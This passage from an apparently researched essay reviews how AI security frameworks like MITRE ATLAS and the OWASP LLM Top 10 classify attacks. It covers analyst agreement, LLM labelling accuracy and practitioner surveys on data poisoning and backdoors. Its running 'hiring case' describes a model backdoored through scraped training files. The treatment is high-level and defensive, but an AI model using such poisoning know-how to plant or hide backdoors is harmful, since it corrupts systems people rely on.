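Even a perfect mapping won't help if two analysts give the same attack different labels. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It is calculated as κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of cases on which the analysts agree and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

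People agree fairly well on broad categories. The two annotators in the GitHub study by Shifat and colleagues reached a κ of 0.76 before discussing their differences. For ATT&CK, *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026) reports 0.68 among people choosing from 114 techniques to label incident reports. That is respectable for so many options, though the annotators followed a six-phase procedure that a busy incident team is unlikely to use.

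Defenders need to know where to apply safeguards more than they need to know an attack's class, but coders agree less about safeguards. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two coders classified attacks on AI agents described in the research literature. They agreed on the main class of attack in 78.6% of cases (κ = 0.75), but on where safeguards should apply in only 40.9% (κ = 0.37).

The coders also disagreed about what to count. One recorded 280 attacks and the other 251, and of the 367 distinct attacks between them, only 164 appeared in both lists. The agreement figures cover only attacks that both coders had recorded, so they leave out the cases where one coder saw an attack and the other saw nothing, or saw part of a larger one. In the hiring case, one analyst might record a single backdoor attack and another a supply-chain attack followed by a poisoning attack. (Raw percentages can mislead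 in the other direction. On one field the coders agreed 99% of the time, yet κ was close to zero because nearly every case had the same answer.)

Language models can label far more incidents than people can, but their accuracy varies by category. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) describes how three models labelled the 6,639 incidents behind the new OWASP ranking. Human checks found that precision (the share of a category's labels that were correct) was 93% for Prompt Injection and Supply Chain. It was 13% for Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which covers attacks on the stores that language models search for documents. The models often confused that category with Data and Model Poisoning. A document planted in such a store could reasonably be given either label, so the confusion is partly due to overlap between the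 categories.

Lambros and Wilson help run the OWASP project, so they had little reason to exaggerate these problems. They also report a smaller test on 46 incidents that OWASP's project on agent security had collected separately. Classifying these under the same scheme reproduced only 26% of the existing labels.

The analysts ranked Data and Model Poisoning using only the expert vote, which had about 29 respondents. They did not use the incident data directly because almost all the poisoning incidents came from one kind of source, and they couldn't estimate how many the models had missed. The category's fifth place in 2026 therefore reflects what those practitioners think, and it would be wrong to cite it as a finding from thousands of incidents.

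Models also have trouble with fine distinctions. *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) used several models to judge whether collections of network traffic contained examples of particular techniques. On one collection, the models split two against two in 34 cases, and the study dropped 12 techniques, 17.6% of its starting list, because the disagreements couldn't be resolved. Haque and colleagues, cited in the study of 114 techniques, found that a third of the models' errors came from confusing one technique with another under the same tactic.

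ATLAS has a similar pair of overlapping entries, Training Data Poisoning (T0020) and Poison AI Model (T0018.000). None of these studies tested whether analysts can tell the two apart or would agree on NIST's poisoning classes. Results for other schemes suggest that most analysts would recognise the hiring case as poisoning, but that fewer would agree on how many entries to record or where to put the controls.

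### What practitioners have reported

Before ATLAS existed, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed developers and security specialists at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Only five of the organisations had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer had no suitable tools for securing their models. The researchers proposed a shared repository of such attacks, preferably as an extension of MITRE's existing framework. The forerunner of ATLAS appeared in October 2020.

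The interviewers also asked each organisation which attack would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning, four chose backdoors and none chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain. (The published counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.) Respondents could choose only one answer, and the questionnaire cited the same research paper as its example of both a backdoor and a supply-chain attack. The same attack was therefore chosen by four organisations as a backdoor and by none as a supply-chain attack. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to be careful about inferring priorities from a list of overlapping categories.

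The interviewees mostly came from large organisations or fields such as finance and cybersecurity, so they were probably better prepared than average. Some mentioned the Tay chatbot, and the researchers suggested that its fame might explain why poisoning came first.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) examined whether companies give outsiders the access that research papers assume. Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who worked with AI. Of these, 71.6% reported that no outsider could access their training data. Only 4.7% reported that outsiders could access both the training data and the inputs to the finished model, as backdoor research usually assumes.

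The 4.7% understates the backdoor problem because it would leave out the hiring company, which would truthfully say that nobody outside can touch its training set, even though it built that set from a stranger's files. Grosse and colleagues recognised this route. Among respondents with closed training data, 10% took more than three-quarters of it from public sources. Of the whole sample, 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties, which lets an attacker compromise a model without access to the company's data.

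Research papers had also concentrated on an unusual kind of company. In 20 of 32 papers on backdoors, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Respondents tended to take either none or a large share of their data from public sources, and the researchers estimated that fewer than 11% took between 10% and 30%. A company that chose its defences from those papers could have prepared for an attack it was unlikely to face.

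The survey found no sign that knowing about AI security changed how much access companies gave outsiders. A smaller study suggests that training at least affects how worried people are. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that a background in security was associated with concern about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning was not. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and some participants were recruited at a security conference. The p-values were also close, at 0.035 for work experience in security and 0.056 for work experience in machine learning, so the difference between the two backgrounds may not be real.

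All three groups of participants answered before MITRE's 2026 revisions, and none of the studies measured whether using a framework made anyone safer.

### When a completed matrix passes for security

Critics of these frameworks worry that filling in a table can replace the work the table is supposed to organise. The hiring company could truthfully tick all four mitigations and the backdoor would still be in its model. It removed duplicates from the data, measured the model's accuracy, checked the dataset's checksum and listed the dataset in an inventory.

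*From Models to Services* found that none of the defences it examined addresses the abuse of a model's computing resources, although OWASP, ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, all list it as a risk. A company could cite all three frameworks in that row of its matrix and still have no protection. The paper's own table exposed this gap, though. A matrix is good at showing where a defence is missing, provided that the people filling it in are willing to leave a cell empty.

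Recording a result in each cell instead of a tick would help. For Validate AI Model, one engineer could plant ten different backdoors in test copies of the hiring model and ask a colleague who doesn't know the triggers to find them. The company can act on an entry like "found four of ten" and repeat the test after changing its methods. An auditor can also ask to see the ten models.

No published study appears to have compared how well organisations resist poisoning with and without one of these frameworks. The closest is *Beyond Single Reports* (2026), which concerns ATT&CK and conventional attack campaigns. For each campaign, it compares the security controls called for by the techniques that experts identified in reports with those called for by a program's labels. The researchers had to extend an existing mapping between techniques and controls by hand, and two of them disagreed 26 times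 about which controls belonged with which techniques.

That design can show whether a wrong label leads to the wrong advice, which studies of agreement can't. It doesn't show whether the right advice would have stopped the attack. Until someone tests that, the hiring company has better reason to rely on a manager who reads the CVs than on a completed matrix.
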